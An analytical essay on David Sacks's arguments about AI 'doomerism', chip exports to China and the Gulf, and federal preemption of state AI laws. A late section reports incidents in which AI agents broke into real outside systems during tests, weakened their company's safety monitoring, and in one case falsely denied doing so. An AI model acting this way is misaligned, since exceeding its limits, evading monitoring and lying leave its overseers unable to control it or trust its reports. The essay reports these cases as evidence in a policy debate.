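# David Sacks on AI risk and "doomerism", as White House AI czar and after

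## The post, and the race with China as a contest for market share (2025)

David Sacks is an American venture capitalist who advised the White House on artificial intelligence (AI) and cryptocurrency from January 2025 to March 2026. He was previously chief operating officer of the payments company PayPal, founded the workplace network Yammer, which Microsoft bought for $1.2 billion in 2012, and co-founded the investment firm Craft Ventures. He is also one of the four hosts of *All-In*, a podcast on technology, business and politics. In office he argued that fears of runaway AI were wrong or exaggerated, and that the winner of the AI race between the United States and China would be the country whose technology the rest of the world used.

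Sacks uses "doomer" broadly for people who warn of grave harm from AI, including those who expect mass unemployment as well as those who worry about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Much of the disagreement is about how capable AI will become, and how quickly. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be able to do roughly any intellectual task a person can, and superintelligence would far exceed the best humans at nearly everything. Some people expect a rapid take-off, a short period in which AI improves AI so fast that its capabilities jump and one developer may end up far ahead. Frontier models are the most capable models at any given time.

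Donald Trump announced Sacks's appointment on 5 December 2024, a month after winning the presidential election. The position was new, and Sacks soon became known as the "AI and crypto czar". Lai and Lowenkron reported in *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar* (2024) that he would be a special government employee, who can work for the government for at most 130 days a year, with or without pay. He did not need Senate confirmation and did not have to sell his investments or disclose them publicly, but he had to recuse himself from matters that could affect their value. Trump also chose him to lead the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), an advisory body without regulatory power, which Sacks still co-chairs.

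Trump announced that Sacks would "guide policy", a fairly accurate description of the job. Sacks ran no department and signed no regulations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the rules on selling chips abroad, and Trump settled the biggest questions himself. Only Congress could pass the federal AI law that Sacks wanted. His influence came from access to the president and from a large audience, which he kept by staying on the podcast while in office.

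### Market share as the measure

Sacks described his idea of the race at an Amazon Web Services conference in Washington on 10 June 2025. According to MeriTalk, he said winning had three components: American companies had to out-innovate their rivals, and the country had to build the most computing infrastructure and the largest "ecosystem" around its technology.

The last of these, an idea from the software business, separates his theory from a simple contest over who has the best model. A platform that attracts many developers gets many applications, the applications bring in users, and the users give more developers a reason to build there. After a while leaving is hard, because code, tools and skills all assume the platform. Sacks gave app stores as his example in a radio interview that December, transcribed as The Hugh Hewitt Show's *David Sacks, President Trump’s Czar On AI* (2025).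 He applied the same reasoning to countries. If China built the biggest ecosystem, the world would run on Chinese technology and Chinese values would spread with it. On this reasoning, a government trying to win should want its chips and models in as many foreign hands as security allows. Sacks complained in June that Washington's instinct was to restrict and control.

Sacks said that if American technology made up, say, 80 percent of global compute (computing power) in five years, "that means that we won". Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation* reports that he repeated the figure in Pittsburgh the next month, this time as the market share of American companies, and said that if Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, had 80 percent, the United States would have done something "very, very wrong". Sriram Krishnan, the White House's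 senior policy adviser for AI, told an audience more bluntly in September that "the metric is market share", according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). Krishnan suggested counting tokens, the fragments of text that models process, but Axios judged this much easier to propose than to do, especially for Chinese systems.

Even with better data, market share would be hard to measure, because a share of the world's compute is different from a share of the world's AI business. A company in Jakarta might run a Chinese open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify) on American chips. That is an American success when measured by compute, but at best half of one when measured by AI business. Lock-in also varies by layer. It is strong in chips, where years of code may depend on one maker's software, and weaker in models, since a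 developer can often switch to another supplier's model with modest changes.

Two aims in the June speech were also in tension. On infrastructure, Sacks said he wanted a large gap in compute between the United States and China, and on the ecosystem, he wanted American chips to spread. The aims are compatible almost everywhere, but each American chip sold in China adds to America's market share while narrowing the compute gap.

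### The Biden rule and the Gulf deals

The theory's first target was the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system of export controls (government limits on selling goods abroad) that the Biden administration issued in its last days, in January 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #55* (2025) explains that the rule sorted countries into three tiers, each with its own restrictions on AI chips and models. On 12 May 2025, three days before the rule was due to take effect, the Commerce Department announced it was rescinding it. Separate controls on sales to China stayed in place.

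Sacks presented the decision in Riyadh the following day, during Trump's tour of the Gulf states. He said the rule had "literally restricted the diffusion" of American technology all over the world, according to Economy Middle East. In June he said officials had treated diffusion as a dirty word when it was how technology companies win. Experts had also criticized the rule as hard to enforce, overly broad and too rigid, and had warned that it might push partners towards Chinese suppliers, according to ORF America's *Trump’s Reversal on AI Diffusion Controls Raises New Questions*.

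The deals from the same tour show what he wanted in its place. The United States agreed to let the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia import advanced chips, potentially more than a million, for new data centres serving both American and Gulf companies, the Council on Foreign Relations reported. According to Particle.news' *Trump Finalizes AI Chip Deals with UAE and Saudi Arabia*, the UAE's part was 500,000 Nvidia chips a year and an American-managed campus of about 26 square kilometres in Abu Dhabi. Particle.news also reported that Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, was to start with 18,000 of Nvidia's newest chips and might receive hundreds of thousands over five years. On Sacks's theory, Huawei will not get these customers. His critics saw a large stock of scarce hardware going to governments with their own ties to China, and thought it might leak there.

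Sacks told the Riyadh audience that people had greatly misunderstood the diversion of chips, and that with a friend like Saudi Arabia diffusion was no risk at all. Later events have weakened his claim about diversion in general. The Commerce Department began looking into Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, in 2024, and by November 2026 the Justice Department was criminally investigating whether it had diverted restricted Nvidia chips to China. Chinese companies can also use chips that stay outside China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes how Megaspeed rented computing power to them from data centres in Southeast Asia.

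A new rule of 19 November 2026 addressed both problems. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it formally removed most of the Biden rule, eighteen months after the government had stopped enforcing it. The new rule requires a licence for chips bound for data centres anywhere in the world that provide significant compute to companies with headquarters in China. It also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, with an exemption for qualifying American companies operating there. These restrictions are narrower than the Biden rule's three tiers, which covered the globe, but eight months after Sacks left the post, the administration had its own list of countries it considered a diversion risk.

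### Older chips for China

People who wanted to keep chips from China disagreed about how likely those sold to the Gulf were to end up there. Selling to China directly was a harder test of the theory. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, had designed the H20 for Chinese buyers, making it weak enough to pass under American limits. In 2025 the administration lifted curbs on it after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump at the White House, according to ChinaTechNews' *How Jensen Huang’s Nvidia return could deepen US rift* (2026). Later that year, after a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a chip several times as powerful as the H20.

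On 16 December 2025, Hugh Hewitt, a conservative radio host who supported the administration's AI policy, asked Sacks why China should have even Nvidia's previous generation of chips. Sacks called it a fair question and answered that American policy under both parties denied China leading-edge chips but allowed it lagging ones. He said the H200 had become a lagging chip now that Nvidia was selling its successor, Blackwell.

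He then gave two reasons for selling. The first was that each Nvidia sale takes revenue from Huawei. China is the world's second-largest chip market, and if Huawei had that market to itself, it would use it to reach scale and then export cheap chips everywhere. The second was that sales keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's software. Programmers write for Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a layer of tools and libraries that Nvidia has built over many years and that does not run on Huawei's hardware. Sacks said that China has several hundred thousand AI developers and that they would rather stay with Nvidia. If they lost access, they would start writing for Huawei, which would then have a software ecosystem as well as a chip.

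In the same answer he conceded that the plan might fail. Citing a report in the *Financial Times*, he said it looked as though Beijing would not let the chips in, because China wanted to be independent in semiconductors and "sees the same thing that we do". Hewitt thought this fully answered the objection, since chips kept out of China could not help a Chinese laboratory. But they also could not take revenue from Huawei or keep anyone on CUDA. The plan required China to become dependent on the chips, and by Sacks's account Beijing understood this and was refusing.

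His opponents on this point wanted to beat China as much as he did, and most were not doomers. They thought he had misjudged what was scarce. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) sums up their aim as depriving Chinese labs of computing power to preserve the American lead. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says in TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* that more Nvidia chips for China means fewer for American firms and a smaller lead.

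Who is right depends largely on what the Chinese buyer would have done otherwise. If it would have bought a comparable Huawei chip, the sale mainly moves money from Huawei to Nvidia, and Sacks has a point. If Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet demand, the H200 gives China computing power it would not have had. McGuire's claim about American firms assumes that Nvidia sells everything it can make. Sacks had given that assumption some support when he told Hewitt there was no bubble, because demand was tremendous and every AI chip in the data centres was in use.

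Lock-in also takes many years to bring benefits, whereas computing power can train a model now. Someone who expects a rapid take-off will care about who has the most compute during a few decisive months, and hardly at all about market share in 2030. Hewitt asked whether the first country to make the breakthroughs would gain an exponentially growing advantage. Sacks said that was possible, then talked about app stores.

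Sacks's forecast about Beijing held up better than his strategy. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider H200 exports case by case, with a 25 percent tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States to China. By May it had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 each. None of the chips had shipped, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*, because Beijing had told domestic companies to pause their orders. In July a senior commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a very small quantity had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent then received about 10,000 each over the summer. By then Chinese-made chips had come to dominate the Chinese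 market, James wrote in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

Nvidia's sales to China of licensed chips of the H200's generation rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that shipments had stopped, without explaining why or for how long. Around 600,000 H200s were then in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing to approve their import, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). So China did not get the large supply of computing power that the hawks feared, more because of Beijing than Washington, and Huawei kept its home market.

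Politics in Washington had meanwhile turned against the sales. Huang resigned in November amid scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, and Nvidia's board reinstated him eleven days later with Trump's encouragement. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the Democrat expected to chair the Senate Banking Committee from January, said his return made it more urgent to pass export control bills, and three Republican committee chairmen in the House said national security questions remained. Huang testified behind closed doors to two House committees in early December, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was due to appear before senators next, according to CBS News' *Howard Lutnick to testify about Nvidia before Senate committee* (2026).

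Sacks estimated in January 2026 that the United States was about six months ahead of China in models, two years in chips and five years in chipmaking equipment, according to a podcast summary by Shortform (2026). That month Fortune (2026) described Chinese research as closing the gap rapidly, with some models matching or beating Western ones on specific reasoning tasks. In December 2026 the strongest public models were still American, and the best Chinese ones were some months behind. The chip sales probably had little effect on that gap either way, because so few chips had reached the mainland.

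### The AI Action Plan

The White House turned these ideas into a general policy in *America's AI Action Plan*, released on 23 July 2025, between the Gulf deals and the H200 decision. The release event, "Winning the AI Race", was a live podcast. Fortune (2025) names the hosts as *All-In* and Hill and Valley, a coalition of legislators and technology investors. The plan's three parts, on innovation, infrastructure and international policy, correspond closely to the three components of Sacks's June speech. It calls for less regulation, faster permits for data centres and power plants, and exports of complete packages of American chips, models and applications to allies.

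The plan also contains passages that might surprise a reader who knew only his attacks on doomers. It acknowledges that the inner workings of frontier models are poorly understood and that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It recommends a research programme under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on interpreting AI systems, controlling them and making them robust against attack. It warns that the most powerful models may soon pose new national security risks, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and calls for the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test frontier models for these dangers. On chips, it even adopts the hawks' premise that the United States should deny advanced compute to its adversaries, and it proposes features to verify a chip's location.

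These are recommendations to federal agencies. The testing depends on partnership with the developers, and the plan gives no agency the power to hold back a model that does badly. But it treats dangerous capabilities as a real possibility that the government should test for. Sacks was one of the three officials who signed the plan's introduction, and within weeks he was publicly arguing that the doomers had been wrong.

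## August 2025: the argument that the doomers were wrong

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and much of the press took it as a sign that AI progress was slowing. Two days later, Sacks wrote in a long post on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the post in full on the blog Marginal Revolution, under the title *David Sacks is correct*.

Sacks said the doomers had predicted a rapid take-off to AGI, in which the leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave its rivals "in the dust" and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. He said the opposite was happening. The leading models had similar scores on benchmarks (standard tests of ability), and companies kept overtaking one another, which he thought should be impossible in a rapid take-off. Models were also specializing in areas such as coding, mathematics or personality,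 and none was becoming all-knowing. Five major American companies were competing at the frontier, and open-weight models offered 80 to 90 percent of the capability for 10 to 20 percent of the cost. He added that models were "still at zero in terms of setting their own objective function", meaning the goal a system works towards, so people had to supply the context, check the output and ask again.

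Sacks still saw strong improvement across the top companies, which he praised as great engineering, and he called the situation "Goldilocks". But he said the race was "highly dynamic so this could change", and that a few companies might end up with the whole market once the investment boom was over.

Cowen was pleased with GPT-5 as a product but thought it was evidence against the more extreme scenarios, both utopian and destructive. He found the replies to Sacks on X "rather unconvincing". Better replies appeared elsewhere over the following weeks.

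### Whether close competition rules out a take-off

Sacks was largely right about the facts in August 2025, since no company was far ahead. How much this counts against a take-off depends on when the doomers expected one to begin. They usually argue that the gap between companies will start to widen only when AI can do a large part of AI research. Until then the companies hire from the same pool of people, buy similar chips and read the same papers, so they should stay close. The best-known scenario of this kind is *AI 2027*, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It put the take-off in 2027, with the leading company's rivals three to nine months behind before then. Someone who fully accepted this scenario would have expected 2025 to look roughly as Sacks described.

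A hypothetical example shows why the timing matters. Company A is three months ahead of company B. While research runs at normal speed, A's lead is worth three months of research, and B can briefly overtake it by releasing a model at the right moment. Now suppose A builds an AI that makes its research five times as fast, and B builds its own three months later. In those three months, A does fifteen months' worth of research and B does three. Counting A's original lead, B is then fifteen months of research behind. B is still three months behind on the calendar, because it now works five times as fast too, but A's advantage in capability is five times as large as before.

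This depends on A keeping the speed-up to itself. If B gets the same AI on the same day, perhaps because A sells it, the gap stays at three months of research, which B can now cover in about eighteen days. So close competition offers some reassurance about a single runaway leader, provided that several companies reach the threshold at nearly the same time, but it is very little evidence about whether any company will reach it.

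Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, objected in *AI #129* (2025) that Sacks kept proclaiming the doomers wrong because "the predicted consequences of things that haven't happened yet, haven't happened yet". Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* adds that a company that had automated AI research would have a powerful incentive to keep quiet and use the discovery internally. Public releases, which Sacks used as evidence, could then look competitive for some time after that company had taken the lead.

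Obsolete and Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* also disputed the idea of a slowdown. They relied on measurements by METR, a research organization that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of programming tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete 50 percent of the time. This figure was nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4 and two hours and seventeen minutes for GPT-5. According to Transformer, GPT-5 was exactly on the existing exponential trend, and the launch risked giving people like Sacks a "false sense of security". This is a good answer to the newspapers that said AI had hit a wall, but a weaker one to Sacks, who had said that progress was strong.

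The evidence from 2025 also gave doomers reason to revise their views. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a safety researcher lowered his probability that AI would be capable of fully automating AI research and development by the start of 2029 from around 25 percent to around 15 percent, and by the start of 2033 from 50 percent to 45 percent. This seems to me a more proportionate response than Sacks's, since the evidence was mostly about timing.

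Sacks made a better argument that autumn in an interview with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, posted on 3 November (a16z's *David Sacks*, 2025). The host mentioned that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected automated AI researchers to exist by 2028. According to the transcript in StationLM's *Replay 2025* (2026), Sacks suspected a "sleight of hand". He argued that a researcher has to set objectives and change course when something fails, so an AI that could do all of that would already be AGI and could not be the means of getting there. He was only "a little bit skeptical", and said several times that we would see.

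The argument works against a complete artificial researcher, but a take-off could start with much less, as long as AI does enough of the work to speed up the whole. The work that people must still do at the old pace limits the speed-up. Thomas Kwa of METR examined this bottleneck in 2026 using Anthropic's figures on its own coding. If coding is half of the work and the other half stays as slow as before, even instant coding can only double the pace. A fivefold speed-up would require AI to take over at least four-fifths of the work, which is demanding but falls short of replacing the researcher. In a review of Anthropic's risk report, METR (2026) criticized the company for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

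Existential risk could also arise without a single leader. Sacks quoted the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who expected "a balance of power between various human/AI fusions" instead of one dominant AGI. This assumes that each AI stays under its humans' control, which people worried about existential risk doubt. Five companies with similar, unreliable control methods could build five systems they cannot control, and competition gives each a reason to rush testing. Open-weight models could also lead to disaster, because users can easily remove their safety features and developers can hardly recall a model after releasing it. Obsolete warns that a series of small steps may eventually produce an open-weight model that can guide someone through starting a pandemic.

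### Orwell instead of the Terminator

In the August post, Sacks wrote that the most likely AI dystopia was "a marriage of corporate and state power". His model for it was the Twitter Files, internal documents that Elon Musk gave to journalists after buying Twitter in 2022. Sacks thinks they exposed government censorship through the company's moderation teams.

He went further in the November interview, saying that the biggest risk of AI was the one George Orwell described, not the one in James Cameron's *The Terminator*. He argued that once people get most of their information through AI, those in power can use it to censor, add ideological bias and rewrite history. His example was an early version of Google's Gemini that depicted George Washington as black, which he blamed on a layer of diversity rules built into the model. He also feared surveillance, because an AI assistant will have every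 detail about its user, which makes it "the perfect tool for the government to monitor and control you".

This is why the number of competing models mattered to him. If one company had the only good model, a government would have to win over just that company, and users who distrusted its answers would have no alternative. With five companies, one that distorted its answers could lose customers to the others. Users could also turn to open-weight models, which they can run on their own hardware without sharing their information. Sacks called open source "synonymous with freedom". He admitted that he worried the market might shrink to one or two winners, as search had, and that he did not really know what to do about it.

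His own example shows that competition is a weak safeguard. By his account, the "deep state" worked with all the social media companies, so having several competitors did not prevent the censorship he objects to. A government can put the same legal or commercial pressure on five AI companies, and each of them will hold its users' private conversations. Open-weight models protect better against this, but they are also available to anyone who wants to misuse them.

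The Orwellian danger and the existential one can both be real, and many people who fear losing control of AI also fear that a small group will use it to seize power. Sacks treats the two dangers as competing concerns mainly because he thinks rules adopted out of fear of runaway AI would give the government the powers over information that he is afraid of.

### Jobs, and "a better web search"

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had warned in the spring of 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 20 percent. At the Amazon conference in June, Sacks said he did not expect "a giant wave of unemployment" and spoke of a "doomer cult", according to Quartz's *Trump AI czar doesn't think the tech will lead to…*. He argued that replacing a whole job is very hard and replacing parts of one is easier, so workers would use AI to get more done. He could imagine economic growth of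 4 or 5 percent as a result.

In August he called apocalyptic predictions of job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself". He used Srinivasan's phrase "middle-to-middle" to describe how AI works, meaning that a person still has to decide what to ask for at the start and check the result at the end. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*, contrasted this with a survey by the employment consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas. It showed a 140 percent jump in layoffs in July 2025, with nearly half connected to AI and "technological updates".

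In a December radio interview with Hugh Hewitt, Sacks cited a Yale Budget Lab study that had found no discernible disruption to the labour market in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. He also said that demand for data centres had raised construction workers' wages by 30 percent. The study was useful evidence about the period it covered, but that period ended in about August 2025. For most of that time, AI meant chatbots that needed a person at every step, so the study provides little evidence about agents, which carry out long tasks on their own.

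Hewitt also asked whether advanced civilizations inevitably destroy themselves with their technology. Sacks laughed and said this was "pretty much in the realm of science fiction". He told listeners to try a chatbot and see that "it's really like a better web search", with no mind of its own and no ability to provide its own objective. He thought the comparison with nuclear weapons was "highly overstretched" because any consumer could use the best AI models, but he acknowledged that AI had military uses. Six weeks earlier, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) had said that most of the world still thought of AI as "chatbots and better search", and that its abilities already went well beyond this.

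### The claims in December 2026

Sacks's post has held up best on competition. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models at the public frontier, and none has a large lead. His estimate for open-weight models also looks reasonable. The Rundown AI reported in December 2026 that Amazon's new open-weight model, Ergo, passed 65 percent of the tasks in Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 percent. Ergo's score was about three-quarters of Claude's, a little below the range Sacks gave for capability, and its cost was at the bottom of his range for cost.

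But the leading companies now keep their best models for internal use, and Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Public benchmarks are therefore a poorer guide to the gaps between companies than they were when Sacks relied on them.

The comparison with web search has failed, because a search engine can only find what somebody has already written. According to Retraction Watch, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in October 2026, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day.

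The evidence on take-off has shifted against Sacks but has not settled the question. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. METR had access to internal data, but outsiders cannot fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

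OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) gives a narrower measure. It estimates that the company's agents completed, unaided, 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25 percent in writing the code that serves models to users. This unevenness fits Sacks's view that AI replaces pieces of a job. The METR estimate suggests that automating those pieces is already enough to speed up research, which Sacks did not allow for in his November argument. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was worried enough in September to call for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

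A doubling is still far from the fivefold speed-up in the example above, and more than one company is using AI to speed up its research. But in the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. This forecast rests mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research, so it adds little independent support to METR's finding. It does show how much has changed since 2025, when the Redwood researcher pushed his dates back. Sacks may yet be right that no take-off is coming, but he was wrong to treat the question as closed.

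Sacks is right that AI does not set its own objectives in the technical sense, since developers choose the objective function, the quantity that a model is trained to maximize. The incidents of 2026 do not show an AI inventing an ultimate purpose for itself. But Sacks also told Hewitt that a chatbot does not try to work out what it should do beyond what its user tells it, and agents have repeatedly gone beyond their instructions.

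*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four such cases, in which Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet, and the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. In October, ABC News reported two cases in which OpenAI's agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI has also published findings on a hacking incident involving its agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR investigated the agents' behaviour independently.

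People had given these agents their tasks, as Sacks could fairly point out, but the usual argument for existential risk does not require an AI to choose its own final goal. An agent given an ordinary goal still chooses the steps towards it, and those steps may include breaking into a system or disabling a monitor. These incidents were far from catastrophic, but they were examples of the behaviour that Sacks had said there was no evidence for.

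Sacks has been right about jobs so far. American unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, Fortune reported in December. That is about 5,000 a month, which is small for the American economy. The bank also estimated that construction employment tied to data centres was 319,000 jobs above trend, which supports his claim to Hewitt about a building boom. The layoff count is rough because companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and it excludes people whom employers never hired.

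The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, within the range Sacks had imagined. He had expected growth to come from workers getting more done, but Axios attributed the upward revision to business investment in AI and consumer spending. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour rose only 2.1 percent from the previous year, at the low end of the range of increases over the past two years. These figures do not yet show the large productivity gains Sacks promised or the mass unemployment Amodei warned about.

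## State AI laws and the claim that fear of AI is organised (May 2025 to March 2026)

By 2025 Congress had passed no law on frontier models, and states were writing their own. Sacks wanted preemption, a federal law that would override state laws on the same subject. He also argued that much of the fear behind the state laws came from a well-funded campaign. He and his podcast co-hosts began attacking Anthropic's motives while the company was lobbying against the first attempt at preemption.

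### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The moratorium would have stopped more than 1,000 bills then moving through state legislatures, according to *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (Tene, 2025). People worried about AI risk objected mainly that it put no federal rules in place of the state laws. Anyone who expected AGI within five years would also have expected it to arrive while the moratorium was still in force.

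Many Republicans objected too. Inside Privacy lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents. Axios (2025) reported that Republican senators thought their states already had valuable AI rules and disliked the provision's link to federal internet grants, which put that money at risk. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed with the provision's sponsor, Ted Cruz, to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt some laws, but then abandoned the deal. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz had given up by then and voted with the majority. It was still a defeat for Sacks, who had supported the measure, as Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) noted.

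Sacks said on *All-In* that more Republicans would come round "as they realize what the blue states are doing" (All-In Predictions, 2025). But a second attempt, in that year's defence bill, also failed, and the White House turned to an executive order.

### The executive order

Trump signed the order on 11 December 2025. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Sacks had championed it and that it followed months of lobbying by OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz. An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state law. Sacks acknowledged this to Hugh Hewitt five days after the signing, saying that the order was "not the preemption itself" and that Congress would have to pass a law.

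*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025) instead gives the government several ways to pressure states. The attorney general had to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws, and states with such laws would lose part of their federal broadband money. The order also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when its powers override state laws that make models alter truthful outputs. Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, were to draft a law for Congress.

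Sacks told Hewitt that the administration would not challenge states over child safety or interfere when communities decided whether to accept a data centre, and that the order listed these exceptions. The order lists them only as limits on the law that he and Kratsios were to propose. The section on the task force has no exceptions, so the states had only Sacks's assurance that they would not be sued over these matters.

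### Fifty regimes, and what SB 53 requires

Sacks's main example was SB 53, a California law of September 2025 that sets reporting rules for AI models. He told The Hugh Hewitt Show that the law was already burdensome and would be far worse "multiplied by 50", with companies reporting to fifty regulators under different definitions and deadlines. He said big companies could always afford to comply, but start-ups would struggle, and America might lose the race with China because of the lost innovation. He added that California's rules would in effect become national because almost all the major AI companies are there. Republican governors could not prevent this, he said, so they needed Trump to do it.

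SB 53 is a poor example of a burden on start-ups. It covers "frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025). An Nvidia H100 chip does roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so a run of that size takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. A start-up that only adapts another company's model should also fall outside the law, because the definition counts the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use.

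Most of the duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which must also have had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including affiliates. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and review it every year. They must also summarize their assessments of a model's risks when they release it, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessments of the risks from using their models internally. Frontier developers with less revenue must publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. They also may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or retaliate against employees who report serious dangers.

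If every state had a law identical to SB 53, those laws would therefore impose nothing on an ordinary start-up, and by Sacks's own account the companies they did burden could afford it. He might reply that states could lower the thresholds. California's legislature wrote that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that more legislation may then be necessary. The state's lawmakers evidently see some value in uniform rules, since SB 53 overrides any city or county rules on frontier developers' handling of catastrophic risk adopted since the start of 2025.

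Sacks's argument works better against Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which dealt with discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and applied even to businesses that only used them. Jared Polis, the Democratic governor who signed it, supported the federal moratorium. According to AEI, he thought a patchwork of state laws would leave consumers worse off.

The complaint about California is also hard to reconcile with the complaint about fifty regimes. If every company follows California's rules, there is only one set of rules. It is reasonable to object that voters in Texas had no say in them, but that objection has little to do with the cost of paperwork.

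In a post on 8 December, quoted by MRC Free Speech America (2025), Sacks argued that a model developed in one state, trained in a second, run in a third and delivered over the internet is "clearly interstate commerce", which the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate. This is a good reason to think Congress can preempt state AI laws, but a weaker reason to think courts should strike them down before Congress does so. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms affected were in other states.

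Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, worried that without the power to regulate AI, states could not protect their citizens or free speech. Some conservatives also feared that a future Democratic administration would use a single federal standard against them. Sacks had applied the same reasoning to AI companies when he said that several competing models made it harder for a government to control information. He answered these objections by saying that Republican states could do little to protect conservatives from bias while California had the most market power, and that only a federal framework could protect them.

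### The March 2026 proposal, and preemption since

The White House released its proposal for Congress on 20 March 2026. Kratsios and Sacks prepared the 27 recommendations, and Sacks left his post days after the release, according to DHInsights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026). The White House (2026) asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development and from penalizing developers when other people use their models unlawfully. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, their zoning powers, and control over their own use of AI. The proposal also opposed a new federal body to write AI rules. Sacks had told Hewitt he leaned towards leaving each use of AI to the agency already responsible for that field, such as the Food and Drug Administration for drug development.

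That approach leaves a gap for frontier models, because no existing agency's field naturally includes a general-purpose model evading its developer's control, one of the dangers SB 53 covers. The proposal would remove such state laws. In their place, it recommends that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand frontier models and plan for any concerns, partly by consulting the developers. It would not require developers to publish or report anything about catastrophic risk. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, called the proposal "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

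By December 2026 Congress had still not passed a preemption law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that in July the FTC asked for comments on a draft statement that federal rules would override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict, and that EPIC replied that the agency had no such power. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued over Colorado's law, but in May, before any court ruled, the state replaced it with a law based on giving people notice. EPIC says the new law drops many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have helped bring about the change, although Governor Polis had wanted one anyway.

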